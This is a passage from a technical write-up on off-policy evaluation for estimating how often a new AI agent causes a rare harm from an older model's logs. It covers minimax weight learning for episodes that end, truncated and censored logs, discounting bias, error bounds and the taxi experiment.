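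Incorrect weights can still give the correct return. Uehara and colleagues point out that a constant weight can be enough if Q is the only test function. In the example, a weight of 17.07 on every step would give the correct probability of harm, although it is wrong for five of the six pairs. But nobody knows Q in advance, so the method has to rule out imbalances for a wider set of test functions.

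### When the weights are unique

Li and colleagues prove that the true occupancy ratio is the only bounded function that makes L zero for every test function, under two conditions:

1. The new model's occupancy is the only solution of its flow equation.
2. The logs have coverage.

The proof uses test functions that are 1 for one pair and 0 elsewhere. If L is zero for each of these, then w × d_b satisfies the new model's flow equation. By the first condition, w × d_b then equals d_π. By the second, dividing by d_b gives the ratio at every pair that matters.

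The first condition can fail if there is a loop with no exit. Suppose the old model sometimes enters a waiting state that the new model never enters but would never leave if it were there. The new model's true occupancy of that state is zero, but the flow equation only requires visits to equal arrivals. Under the new model, all arrivals come from the state itself, so any number of visits satisfies the equation. With finitely many states, assuming that every policy eventually ends its episodes rules out such loops.

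If the second condition fails, no weights can balance the equations, because the missing pairs have no logged steps to reweight. This condition is weaker than the one in Uehara and colleagues' uniqueness result, which requires the logs to cover every possible pair, including those the new model never visits.

The preprint has a few misprints. Its definition of the ratio has the target policy's occupancy in both the numerator and the denominator, but the denominator should be the behaviour policy's. Two versions of the flow equation have π(s|a) instead of π(a|s), and one sum in the tabular example is missing the weight.

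### The tabular algorithm

When there are few enough states and actions to list, the min-max problem becomes ordinary least squares. If the vector c holds the imbalance at each state-action pair, the error L for a test function q is the sum of q(s, a) × c(s, a) over all pairs. The largest possible L² among all q whose squared values add up to 1 is the sum of the squared entries of c. The min-max problem therefore reduces to choosing the weights that minimise this sum.

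The algorithm builds a square matrix A with a row and a column for each pair, starting from zeros:

1. For each logged step, take the row for (s_t, a_t) and subtract 1 in the column for the same pair.
2. In the same row, add π(a|s_{t+1}) in the column for (s_{t+1}, a), for every action a. Skip this if the step ended the episode.
3. Divide the matrix by the number of logs, m.
4. Build a vector b with the entry μ(s) × π(a|s) for each pair.
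5. Solve Aᵀw = −b for the weights by least squares.
6. Multiply each logged reward by the weight for its pair, and average the totals over logs.

The example has six pairs, so this is a system of six equations in six unknowns.

In a table, this procedure gives the same answer as a much simpler one. Let N(s, a) be the number of times that a pair occurs in the logs, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times it leads to s′. The equation for one pair in step 5 is

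w(s, a) × N(s, a)/m = π(a|s) × [ μ(s) + sum over (s′, a′) of w(s′, a′) × N(s′, a′, s)/m ].

Now define x(s, a) = w(s, a) × N(s, a)/m, the estimated occupancy under the new model, and the observed transition frequency P̂(s|s′, a′) = N(s′, a′, s) / N(s′, a′). Substituting these gives

x(s, a) = π(a|s) × [ μ(s) + sum over (s′, a′) of P̂(s|s′, a′) × x(s′, a′) ].

This is the new model's flow equation with observed frequencies in place of the true transition probabilities. The final estimate is the sum, over all pairs, of x(s, a) times the pair's average logged reward. The developer could therefore get the same estimate without weights, by counting transitions and calculating from those counts how often the new model's actions would lead to the harm. Uehara and colleagues state the corresponding equivalence for MWL.

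Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Stochastic Shortest Path*, take this direct route for tasks that end at a goal. Their algorithm estimates the transition table and average costs, then solves for the expected total cost by repeated updates. To make the updates converge, it gives every state-action pair a small added probability of ending the episode, and this probability shrinks as data accumulate. It treats pairs missing from the logs as having the minimum cost and ending the episode immediately. If the cost represents harm, this amounts to assuming that unobserved actions are safe.

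The equivalence also explains why estimated ratios can be much better than exact ones. With 100,000 logs, exact ratios gave a relative standard error of 11.4%. The tabular estimate's is about 2.7%, the same as for fitted Q-evaluation with a separate value for each pair. Suppose that, by chance, 90 logs contain the stage-three shortcut instead of the expected 77, while everything else about the transitions is as expected. The exact ratio would then give an estimate of 17.07 × 90 / 100,000 = 1.54%. But a stage-three shortcut always causes the harm, so the extra ones add no information about the environment and only reflect how often the old model happened to take the shortcut. MWLA lowers the weight to 14.65 to compensate, and the estimate stays at 1.318%.

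The remaining uncertainty is about the environment, such as how often a normal step ends the task, and the logs contain about a million steps with information about that. The harm must still appear in the logs at least once, because otherwise the estimate is zero.

### If the old model's action probabilities are known

Li and colleagues also describe a variant, MSWLA, for a known behaviour policy. It estimates one ratio per state, w(s) = d_π(s) / d_b(s), where d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s. The weight for a step is this ratio times the action ratio π(a|s) / b(a|s). The balance condition becomes

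w(s) × N(s)/m = μ(s) + (1/m) × sum over logged arrivals at s of w(s_t) × ρ_t,

where s_t is the state before the arrival and ρ_t is the action ratio on that step. The example now has three unknowns instead of six.

Using the known action probabilities makes the estimate worse in the example, raising the relative standard error from 2.7% to 11.4%. The variant multiplies each shortcut by exactly 3, whether or not the old model happened to take more shortcuts than usual. With 90 harmful logs instead of 77, its estimate is 1.54%, the same as with exact ratios. Replacing the known probabilities with the frequencies observed in the logs would correct for this chance variation and give the MWLA estimate again. Li and colleagues cite a similar result for product weights, where estimating the behaviour policy gives a lower variance in large samples than using the true one.

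Uehara and colleagues prove a general version for discounted problems. In the tabular setting, their state-action method reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples, but the state-only method does not. They add that explicit action ratios may work better when data are scarce.

A table of state-action pairs needs repeated observations of each pair, and these are scarce when there are many possible actions. Xie and colleagues designed their state-based method for problems with few states but too many actions for such a table. If an action is a whole message from a language model, almost every action in the logs will be unique, so most rows of the table would have only one observation. A state ratio can pool all the messages sent from the same state, but the estimate is then subject to the variance of the action ratios.

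### When there are too many states for a table

With large state spaces, the developer chooses a family of functions for the weights and another for the test functions. Neural networks can represent both, but the min-max problem is then hard to optimise. If the test functions come from a kernel, which measures the similarity of two pairs, the inner maximisation has an exact formula. If both families consist of linear combinations of the same features, the problem again reduces to a linear system.

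The weight-based approach has an advantage over simpler methods because it requires neither a model that predicts the next state nor the completeness condition of fitted Q-evaluation. For minimax weight learning (MWL), it is enough that the weight family contains the true ratio and that some weighted average of the test functions equals the true Q.

Those requirements are still strong when the outcome is rare. Suppose both families distinguish between shortcuts and normal steps but not between stages. MWLA then estimates 0.236%, which is 82% too low, the same error as fitted Q-evaluation with merged stages. The equations still hold for every test function in the family, because each function gives a shortcut or a normal step the same value in stage three as in stage one.

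For discounted problems, Uehara and colleagues combine the weights with a fitted Q in a doubly robust estimate. Li and colleagues leave open whether this can work for MWLA. The basic identity does carry over to episodes that end:

v = sum of μ(s) × q(s, π) + sum of d_b(s, a) × w(s, a) × [ R(s, a) + average of q(s′, π) − q(s, a) ].

If q is the true Q, the bracket is zero and the first term is the return. If w is the true ratio, the flow equation makes the terms in q cancel. We lack an analysis of the error when q and w are both estimated from the same truncated logs.

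### Absorbing and discounted problems

Any discounted problem can be rewritten as an absorbing one by adding a new absorbing state, multiplying every existing transition probability by γ, and sending the remaining probability, 1 − γ, to the new state. The process is then still running after t steps with probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted reward at that point equals the expected discounted reward in the original problem. Yin and colleagues describe the added state as a "ghost" goal. With γ = 0.99, the process reaches it after 100 steps on average.

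The reverse is not generally possible, because a single discount factor cannot represent a chance of ending that varies with the state and action. Li and colleagues add that even when the two problems match mathematically, the evaluator knows γ in a discounted problem but has to estimate the chance of ending from the logs in an absorbing one, because it is part of the environment.

A common workaround is to treat each finished episode as staying in its absorbing state forever, then apply a discounted method with γ close to 1. Average-reward methods don't work here, because a process that stays forever in a state without rewards has a long-run average reward of zero under every policy. But adding a discount changes the quantity being estimated. For the new model, whose true outcome probability is 1.318%, the discounted values are as follows:

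| Discount factor γ | Discounted return | Error relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.707% | −46% |
| 0.98 | 0.860% | −35% |
| 0.99 | 1.058% | −20% |
| 0.995 | 1.179% | −11% |
| 0.999 | 1.289% | −2% |

Even unlimited data would not remove these errors, and they are larger for later outcomes. With γ = 0.99, a harm at step 200 would count about 14% as much as a harm at step 1.

Moving γ closer to 1 reduces this bias, but it also shrinks the share of the occupancy that comes from real steps. Discounted methods rescale occupancies to add up to 1, and that total includes the imagined steps after an episode ends. With γ = 0.999, the new model's real steps make up only about 1% of the total, so a weight function could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong on the real steps. MWLA avoids both problems by setting γ to exactly 1 and leaving the occupancies unscaled, which is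 possible because episodes end.

Li and colleagues tested the workaround in a simulated taxi task by running MWL with four discount factors from 0.97 to 0.995. MWL's error barely changed as the number of logs rose from 15,000 to 50,000, which suggests that most of the error was bias. MWLA was significantly more accurate. The best discount factor for MWL was 0.98, not the one closest to 1. They could identify the best factor only because they knew the true return, and they know of no way to choose a factor without knowing that return.

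## What happens to the estimate when logs are cut off early?

Suppose the developer's software records at most 20 steps of each episode, so the truncation level H is 20. Only 12.4% of the old model's logs stop while the agent is still working, but any harm after step 20 must occur in those episodes. Harms after step 20 make up 62.5% of the old model's harms and 52.4% of the new model's, so in 100,000 old-model logs, the harm appears about 29 times instead of 77.

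More logs of the same kind would still miss the later harms. To separate this error from random error, we report each estimate's large-sample limit below, which is the value it approaches as the number of logs grows. The true value is still 1.318%.

### Reading a cut log as a finished one

Truncation bias is the error from treating the end of a log as the end of the episode. In the simplest case, the developer counts every unfinished log as harmless. Product importance sampling then gives 0.627%, which is the new model's probability of causing harm within 20 steps. The weights are correct for every harm in the logs, but the estimate omits harms that happened after the logs ended.

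Discarding the unfinished logs hardly helps. The average over the remaining logs is only 0.72%, because the discarded episodes are the most dangerous. An episode in which the new model is still running after step 20 has a 5.5% chance of eventually causing the harm, about four times the model's average.

The flow equation can give an even worse estimate. The tabular algorithm of MWLA, Li and colleagues' weight-learning method for episodes that end, leaves out the next state when a step ends the episode. If the logging software marks step 20 as an ending, the algorithm leaves out the next state there too, and the estimate falls to 0.559%. In the old model's logs, step 20 accounts for 1.4% of the steps in stage one, 4.3% in stage two and 8.3% in stage three, which agents tend to reach late. The flow equation doesn't track the step number, so it applies each stage's rate of false endings to every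 visit to that stage, even one on step 5.

The new model moves through the stages faster, so fewer of its steps would fall on step 20. If it had produced the logs itself, the same calculation would give 0.627%. The remaining shortfall comes from applying the old model's rate of false endings to the new model. Pardo and colleagues describe the underlying effect in their work on time limits. When an agent cannot observe the time, a time limit appears to it as a random ending, and the apparent chance of that ending depends on the agent's behaviour. For example, the apparent chance of ending in the starting state is 1/T if the agent stays there for all T steps, and zero if it always moves away.

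Occupancy ratios that are correct for complete episodes also fail on cut logs. The ratio for the stage-three shortcut is 17.07, but only 0.0289% of the cut logs contain that step, so the estimate is 0.494%.

| Method applied to logs cut at 20 steps | Estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Product importance sampling, cut logs read as harmless | 0.627% | −52% |
| Flow equation, cuts coded as terminations | 0.559% | −58% |
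| Exact occupancy ratios for complete episodes | 0.494% | −63% |
| Flow equation, cuts coded as unfinished | 1.318% | 0 |

### Why the next state is enough

The last row of the table uses the same 20 steps as the other rows. The only difference is that the algorithm treats step 20 like any other step and includes the state that followed it, unless that state was a true end. The logs in Li and colleagues' set-up contain this state.

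The paper's error analysis compares the estimated weights with the occupancy ratio for complete episodes and accounts for truncation with a separate term that shrinks as H grows. The argument below is derived from the paper's equations but is not one of its theorems. It shows that, under certain conditions, the large-sample estimate has no truncation bias.

Let d_b^H(s, a) be the expected number of times that an old-model log records the pair (s, a) in its first H steps. Cutting the logs reduces this number, but it doesn't change where the pair leads. On every recorded step, the environment picks the next state with the same probabilities as before. The expected number of recorded moves from (s, a) to s′ is therefore

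d_b^H(s, a, s′) = d_b^H(s, a) × P(s′|s, a).

Putting these quantities into the error function gives

L_H(w, q) = sum of w(s, a) × d_b^H(s, a) × [ average of q(s′, π) − q(s, a) ] + sum of μ(s) × q(s, π).

Now write x(s, a) for w(s, a) × d_b^H(s, a). As with complete logs, L_H is zero for every test function q exactly when x satisfies the new model's flow equation, and H does not appear in that equation. If its only solution is the new model's occupancy over complete episodes, d_π, then the weights must be

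w_H(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_b^H(s, a).

The numerator covers complete episodes, while the denominator covers only the recorded steps. Multiplying the logged rewards by these weights gives

sum of d_b^H(s, a) × w_H(s, a) × R(s, a) = sum of d_π(s, a) × R(s, a) = v,

which is the expected return over complete episodes. The weights for the example are as follows.

| State-action pair | Old model's recorded visits, H = 20 | Weight, complete logs | Weight, cut logs |
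|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, normal | 8.18 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Stage one, shortcut | 0.0826 | 2.57 | 2.86 |
| Stage two, normal | 0.548 | 2.17 | 3.29 |
| Stage two, shortcut | 0.00553 | 6.63 | 10.09 |
| Stage three, normal | 0.0286 | 5.58 | 14.89 |
| Stage three, shortcut | 0.000289 | 17.07 | 45.58 |

The weights increase most for the pairs that lost the most visits. For the stage-three shortcut, 45.58 × 0.0289% is again 1.318%.

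All the logs end by step 20, but they record how often each stage leads to the next. The flow equation combines these frequencies to describe episodes of any length. If one agent reaches stage three on its last recorded step, the evidence about what tends to happen next comes from other agents that reached stage three earlier in their logs.

Researchers in causal inference use the same idea to predict long-term effects from short experiments. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, consider treatments that last as long as the outcome takes to develop, such as a medicine taken regularly or a lasting change to an online platform. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) describes this approach as using short-term data to observe how the process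 changes over time and projecting the long-run outcome from those observations.

The older alternative uses a surrogate, a short-term measurement that stands in for the long-term outcome. Tran and colleagues argue that surrogates are unsuitable for a continuing treatment, because the treatment keeps affecting the outcome after the measurement. A new AI model is such a treatment. Suppose the developer used the stage reached by step 20 as a surrogate and used old-model data to estimate the chance of later harm from each stage. The estimate would be 0.81%, but it would leave out the effect of the new model continuing to take shortcuts three times as often as the old model after step 20.

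### What the derivation requires

As with complete logs, the state must be Markov, and the new model's flow equation must have only one solution. Truncated logs also require stable dynamics, coverage within H steps, and a large enough family of weight functions.

The estimate is valid only if the dynamics do not change with time. Suppose that after step 20 a normal step ended the task with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, perhaps because long tasks are harder to finish. The new model's true outcome probability would then be about 2.2%. The logs would be the same, so the estimate would still be 1.318%. A developer can check whether the dynamics drift during the first 20 steps, but these logs contain no evidence about later steps. Adding the step number to the state would not solve the problem, because stage three on step 25 would then be a separate state that no log contains.

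Coverage must hold within the recorded steps, and with H = 2 it fails. An agent needs two shortcuts to reach stage three, so about one old-model log in 10,000 reaches it after step 2, but no log contains an action taken there. The flow equation requires the new model to make 0.44 visits to stage three per episode, and no weights can produce these from zero recorded steps. The logs also contain no harm, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. The old model's complete episodes do cover stage three, so coverage fails only because of the cap.

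With H = 3, the large-sample limit is already 1.318%, but getting near it would take an enormous number of logs. Only one old-model log in a million contains three shortcuts in its first three steps, and the weight on the third shortcut would be about 13,200. With 100,000 logs, there is a 90% chance that none shows the harm, in which case the estimate is zero. At H = 20, the same number of logs gives a relative standard error of about 4.4%, compared with 2.7% for complete logs. If the next state is available, truncation at 20 steps reduces precision somewhat but adds no bias.

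The family of weight functions must also contain w_H. This is a stronger requirement than for complete logs because the weights are larger. A developer who capped all weights at 20 would exclude the correct value of 45.58, even though complete logs need only weights below 20. The estimate could then be at most 20 × 0.0289% = 0.578%.

### Time limits in training and in robotics

Methods that learn a value function have a corresponding remedy, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. Bootstrapping here means using the current estimate of a state's value in place of unobserved rewards. They write the value of a state as the reward up to the time limit plus the value of the state reached at the limit. In the example, the new model's 1.318% splits as follows.

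| Where the new model is after step 20 | Share of episodes | Chance of harm from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already caused | 0.627% | – | 0.627% |
| Stage one | 6.61% | 1.32% | 0.087% |
| Stage two | 4.54% | 5.58% | 0.254% |
| Stage three | 1.48% | 23.62% | 0.350% |

Setting the value at the cut to zero removes the last three contributions. Pardo and colleagues call it "a common mistake" to treat time-outs as true endings in this way.

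Pardo and colleagues trained policies rather than evaluating them from another policy's logs, but their experiments show how much can be learned from short episodes. In one simulation, a one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. The researchers trained it on 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and tested it over 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping at the time limit did far better on this task than the standard treatment. The method depends on reliable value estimates for the states where episodes stop, so the coverage requirement applies here too. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that short episodes explore enough of the environment.

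Robotics researchers still face this problem when they evaluate policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that keep trying until they succeed or run out of time. The data show only whether the robot completed the task, so a policy that had failed permanently looks the same as one that needed another minute. If the evaluator counts both as failures, the estimate understates how good the policy is.

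The method first learns values from successful episodes alone, where the number of steps to completion is known, and then uses these values to correct the timed-out episodes. If the robot in a timed-out episode passed through a state that also occurs in a successful one, the method gives that state and the ones before it a better value than outright failure. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so in practice the method uses a neural network to identify states that are similar enough.

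The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, pick-and-place and fitting a square nut onto a peg, and on a real cloth-folding task in which a person controlled the arm. The time limits were 250, 200 and 300 steps respectively, and half the episodes in each data set were successes. One measure was the share of moments in the final stretch of each successful episode at which the predicted number of steps to completion was smaller than the length of the stretch. The new method scored highest on all three tasks, and more than twice as high as the next-best method on cloth folding. But it did slightly worse than the alternatives at recognising timed-out episodes as unlikely to succeed soon.

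The correction itself causes that weakness. Wang, Bowden and colleagues note that the network has no definite rule for deciding when two states match, so it can be too optimistic. They also found less benefit on the nut-and-peg task, where the policy could not recover after dropping the nut. If the outcome were a harm instead of a success, the same error would exaggerate the risk. The matching rule would not help in the three-stage example, because every log, harmful or not, starts in stage one. The flow equation avoids this problem by counting how often a state leads to each next state, not just whether it has ever led to the outcome.

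The robotics method evaluates only the policy that produced the episodes and doesn't correct for the difference between an old policy and a new one. Its values represent distance from completion, not a probability.

### Cuts that depend on what would have come next

A cap of 20 steps ends a log regardless of what the agent was about to do, but other cuts can depend on what the agent does. A user may leave because the next answer is bad, or a filter may stop a response because of what it contains.

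A small mistake in handling the cap can create the same problem. Suppose the software saves the action on step 20 but saves its result only if the episode ended there. If the developer then drops every step without a known result, the data keep all the endings on step 20 and none of the continuations. The task then appears to end more often than it does, and the estimate falls to 1.19%. Dropping step 20 from every log, including those that ended there, restores the estimate to 1.318%, because this is the same as setting H to 19.

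*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the distinction for logs in which every step after the first missing one is also missing. The missingness is ignorable if, given everything recorded so far, whether the next step is recorded does not depend on that step's reward or next state. Otherwise, it is nonignorable, or informative.

With ignorable cuts, an estimator that simply uses the recorded steps still converges to the true value. Wang, Xu and colleagues prove this for an estimator based on the Bellman equation and for minimax weight learning, the discounted method that MWLA extends. As in the derivation for H = 20, this works because the recorded steps remain representative of where each state-action pair leads. For example, if users often left once the agent reached stage three, the logs would contain fewer stage-three steps,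 but those steps would still lead to each next state with the same probability.

Product importance sampling lacks this protection because it needs the whole episode. If each step has a 5% chance of a recording failure that leaves the rest of the log blank, the flow equation still gives 1.318%, but product importance sampling gives 0.466% when it counts the interrupted logs as harmless.

Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death, calls records that stop early censored. A common correction is to weight each complete record by the inverse of its probability of remaining uncensored. In the example with recording failures, a log has a 0.95^t chance of lasting through step t, so the weight of a log that shows the harm on step t is multiplied by 1/0.95^t. This restores the estimate to 1.318%, but the extra weights increase its variance. They also cannot correct for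 a fixed cap, because the chance of recording a harm on step 21 is then zero.

Informative cuts also bias the flow equation. Suppose half of the users whose task has just ended harmlessly close the window before the software records the last step, so their logs look unfinished. Among recorded normal steps, the share that end the task falls from 10% to 5.3%. Tasks then appear to last longer than they do, with more time for the agent to take shortcuts, and the estimate rises to 5.07%, almost four times the true value. Coding cut logs as unfinished is therefore not always the cautious or accurate choice.

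Wang, Xu and colleagues apply censoring weights to single steps. If λ is the probability that a step goes unrecorded, given its state, action, reward and next state, each recorded step receives the weight

1 / (1 − λ).

In the example, λ is one half for harmless endings and zero for everything else. Recorded harmless endings therefore count double, which returns their share to 10% and the estimate to 1.318%.

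Finding λ is difficult because it depends on results that are missing from the steps in question. Wang, Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the recorded data cannot determine λ without extra information, even when the evaluator knows the general form of all the probabilities involved. They use a shadow variable, a recorded quantity that helps predict the next reward and state but has no separate effect on whether the step is recorded. For an agent, the type of task might qualify if it predicts how the next step will turn out and users decide whether to leave based only on that step. The evaluator cannot tell from the logs alone whether cuts are ignorable, and has to argue the point from knowledge of how the system works.

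In the simulation, episodes with high rewards were more likely to stop early. The method that ignored this had a bias of about −0.6 with both 500 and 1,000 logs. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 logs but only 82% with 1,000, because the larger data set gave narrower intervals around the same wrong value. With censoring weights and 1,000 logs, the bias was close to zero and the intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

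The researchers also used hospital records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 72% of the patients had incomplete records for the 48-hour period, mostly because they left intensive care early, and those patients were probably healthier. The weights changed the estimates only slightly, for example from 4.46 to 4.54 for one treatment policy, and nobody knows the true values. For a clearer test, the researchers took 4,490 complete records and removed steps using a rule they chose. The estimate for that policy was 2.16 from the complete data. From the cut data, it was 1.44 without the weights and 2.23 with them. All four policies showed the same pattern, although the standard errors were large, at about 0.5 to 0.8 for the cut data. The test also favoured the weights, because the fitted model of the missing steps used the same patient measurements as the rule that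 removed them.

A safety filter may also stop a response before the log records the action. Suppose a filter stopped half of all the old model's shortcuts this way, and the new model will run without it. Product importance sampling would give 0.165%, because a harmful log now requires three shortcuts in a row to get past the filter. The tabular flow equation would still give 1.318%, because it takes the shortcut rate from the new model itself and uses the logs only to estimate where shortcuts lead. But this works only if the recorded shortcuts are typical. A filter that stopped only the dangerous ones would make shortcuts look safe, and a filter that caught every stage-three shortcut would leave the logs with no coverage of that action at that stage.

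### Counting the cut as an outcome

The developer can treat a cut as one of the ways an episode may end, instead of asking what would have happened after it. Survival analysts call these possible endings competing risks. With the 20-step cap, the new model causes harm in 0.627% of episodes, ends the task harmlessly in 86.7%, and is still running in 12.6%. These figures describe only the recorded period, so they require no assumption about later steps. They are particularly useful if the cut is a real event in deployment, such as an intervention by a filter that will remain in place.

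Reinforcement learning researchers often assign the cut a reward or penalty. Wang, Xu and colleagues mention penalties of −10 or −100 for hitting a wall, and object that the choice can greatly affect the estimated value. In the example, if each cut counts as a fraction c of a harm, the estimate is 0.627% + 12.6% × c. Setting c to zero gives the truncation bias described earlier. The estimate is correct only when c is about 5.5%, the chance that an unfinished episode goes on to cause harm. A developer who knew that chance would not need the penalty.

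### Estimating only the first H steps

The developer can also limit the question to harm within H steps. The 0.627% from product importance sampling is then exactly right. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) likewise limit their target to H steps in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. They observe at most H steps of each episode and estimate the expected discounted reward over those steps, which they call the H-step value. If an episode ends sooner, the reward for the remaining steps is zero. Their weights compare how often the two policies visit a state-action pair within H steps.

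Without discounting, the possible targets differ only in which visits the weight counts. For the stage-three shortcut in logs cut at 20 steps, the possibilities are as follows.

| New model's visits | Old model's visits | Weight | Estimate | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete episodes | Complete episodes | 17.07 | 0.494% | Neither target |
| First 20 steps | First 20 steps | 21.68 | 0.627% | Harm within 20 steps |
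| Complete episodes | First 20 steps | 45.58 | 1.318% | Harm at any time |

The flow equation for complete episodes does not produce the weight in the middle row, because it does not track how many steps have passed. The developer can instead start from the initial states and apply the new model's action probabilities and the observed transition frequencies 20 times. Summing the new model's expected visits over these steps gives its 20-step occupancies.

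Estimating the H-step value requires fewer assumptions. The dynamics may change after step 20, because later steps don't affect this value. If the developer uses product importance sampling, the state doesn't have to be Markov either. The logs must still cover everything the new model can do within H steps. Where they don't, Li, Bi and Ding propose running a limited number of extra trials that target the missing pairs.

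A short window can distort comparisons between models. Within 20 steps, the new model is 21.7 times as likely as the old one to cause harm, but over complete episodes it is 17.1 times as likely. The window exaggerates the difference because the new model's harms come sooner. If they came later than the old model's, the window would understate the difference and could even make the more dangerous model look safer.

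The H-step value is also only a lower limit on the probability of harm at any time. For a deployment without the cap, the developer would have to report 0.627% as the risk within 20 steps and state separately that 12.6% of the new model's episodes would still be running then. Assuming that all of those episodes end in harm gives an upper limit, but a very loose one here.

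## How large are the errors in theory and in experiments?

With unlimited logs, the flow equation recovers the new model's outcome probability of 1.318% even if every log stops at step 20. A developer has only m logs and needs to know how far the estimate is likely to be from the true probability. Several papers prove upper limits on this error for large classes of problems. For a rare outcome, such a limit can be hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it needs checking against experiments and worked examples.

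### The error theorem for MWLA

Li and colleagues prove a limit on MWLA's mean squared error that depends on both m and the truncation level H. For short logs, it is

mean squared error ≤ C × [ e^(−2λH) + H² × ln m / m ] + 8 × min over w of max over q of L(w, q)²,

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or H.

The term e^(−2λH) accounts for truncation, and λ describes how quickly long episodes become rare. Li and colleagues assume that, for some positive λ, the average of e^(λT) over old-model episodes is a finite number M, where T is episode length. The chance that an episode lasts at least t steps is then at most M × e^(−λt). In the three-stage example, the old model stays in its current stage with probability 0.891 on each step, so any λ below 0.115 satisfies the assumption. With λ = 0.09, M is about 7.1.

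Li and colleagues also assume a common limit on the expected number of remaining steps, whatever the state and policy, which guarantees that such a λ exists. Without that limit, the chance of lasting longer than t steps might fall only as 1/t², and the average of e^(λT) would then be infinite for every positive λ. If the limit is K steps, at least half of all running episodes must end within the next 2K steps, so long episodes become rare exponentially fast. However, this argument only guarantees values of λ up to about 0.35/K. For an agent with K = 1,000, the truncation term could stay above one half until H reached about 1,000.

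The term H² × ln m / m accounts for sampling error. A log of H steps can contribute up to H times as much error as a single step, and squaring that factor gives H². The factor ln m appears because the guarantee covers every candidate weight function and test function at once.

The last term is the approximation error, which is zero if the family of weight functions contains the true occupancy ratio. The theorem also requires the test functions to include the new model's true Q. If they don't, a second version of the theorem replaces the 8 with 16 and adds a term for the part of Q that the test functions cannot represent. For example, when both families merge the three stages, the weights balance every equation in the family, so the original approximation term is zero. The estimate is still 82% too low, and the added term accounts for all of that error. The developer cannot calculate this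 term without knowing Q.

When the logs are long enough, the limit no longer depends on H, and C × ln³ m / m replaces its first two terms. The proof doesn't need the steps after a cut-off proportional to ln m, because so few episodes last that long. Replacing H with ln m in the sampling term gives ln³ m / m. In the example, with 100,000 logs and λ = 0.09, this limit applies when H is at least 65. Li and colleagues conclude that MWLA avoids the curse of horizon. The corresponding limit for MWL, the discounted method, is of order ln m / m, so the limit for MWLA has an extra factor of ln² m, or about 133 for 100,000 logs.

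### Applying the theorem to a rare outcome

The theorem limits the absolute error, but estimating a rare outcome requires a small relative error. Suppose an outcome occurs in one episode in 1,000 and the developer wants a typical error of 10⁻⁴, which is 10% of the true value. If C is 1 and the approximation error is zero, ln³ m / m must equal 10⁻⁸, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹² logs. Running the new model 100,000 times and counting how often the outcome occurs would give the same accuracy. If the outcome occurred once in a million episodes, an error of 10⁻⁴ would be 100 times the true value, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee even with trillions of logs.

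The real constant is much larger than 1. In the proof, it includes the fourth power of the sum of the largest weights allowed for each state-action pair. The six true ratios in the example already add up to 34.9, which makes the constant greater than a billion. With C = 10⁹, the limit on the squared error stays above 1 until m reaches about 3 × 10¹³. It is uninformative until then because an estimate of a probability can't be off by more than 1.

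The limit is also loose for the 100,000 logs cut at 20 steps. With C = 1 and λ = 0.09, the truncation term is 0.027 and the sampling term is 0.046, so the theorem allows a typical error of 27 percentage points. The actual typical error is about 0.06 percentage points, as derived below. The truncation term alone allows an error of 17 percentage points, although cutting these logs adds no bias when the next state is available. The proof compares the cut logs with complete ones and assumes that every missing step adds the largest possible error. It also overestimates the number of missing steps, because its inequality allows for 13 when old-model episodes lose an average of 1.25.

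Li and colleagues use Markov's inequality to convert the limit into a confidence statement, which makes it even looser. At 95% confidence, the allowed error is √20, or about 4.5, times the root mean squared error. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error changes with m and H, but a developer cannot use it to decide how many logs are enough.

### The taxi experiment

Li and colleagues tested MWLA in a simulated taxi problem on a five-by-five grid. Passengers appear and disappear at random at the four corners, and the taxi must pick one up and deliver them to a chosen corner, which ends the episode. The problem has 2,000 states, which combine 25 taxi positions, 16 patterns of waiting passengers and 5 taxi conditions (empty, or carrying a passenger to one of four destinations). The taxi loses 2 points per step when empty and 1 point per step with a passenger, but no points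 for the final delivery.

The researchers trained the target policy for 400,000 iterations and a second policy for 60,000. The behaviour policy was a mixture of the two, with a weight of 0.2 or 0.4 on the target policy. The mixture guarantees coverage and keeps every action ratio at most 5, so the problem may be easier than comparing two independently trained models. To find the true return, the researchers averaged 2 million runs of the target policy, each cut off at 500 steps.

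They compared five methods:

- MWLA;
- MSWLA, the variant that uses known action probabilities;
- product importance sampling;
- a simple average over the behaviour policy's logs;
- a simple average over runs of the target policy itself.

The number of logs ranged from 15,000 to 50,000 and H from 20 to 200, and the researchers repeated each combination 100 times. The errors of MWLA and MSWLA fell as H first increased, then levelled off. Both methods had much smaller errors than the other three. MWLA was moderately better than MSWLA, which had slightly less bias but more variable estimates. The paper reports these results only in graphs, without exact error ratios.

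MWLA did better than running the target policy directly, but the researchers also cut the direct runs at H. A simple average of those runs omits all outcomes after H, which MWLA can account for. The early improvement as H increased fits the truncation term in the theorem, but it would also occur if short logs contained too few visits to some states. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

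In the comparison with discounted MWL, the researchers used the 0.2 mixture and logs of up to 100 or 150 steps, which they split into single transitions for MWL. MWL did better with a discount factor of 0.98 than with 0.995, which discounting alone cannot explain. Every reward in the task is zero or negative, so the exact discounted return moves steadily towards the true return as the factor approaches 1. Some other error in MWL must have grown as the factor rose, and the paper does not identify it.

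The taxi experiment provides little evidence about rare outcomes. Almost every step carries a penalty, so every log contains information about the return. A method could perform well in this experiment and still fail on an outcome that appears in only 77 of 100,000 logs.

### Limits for fixed horizons and shortest paths

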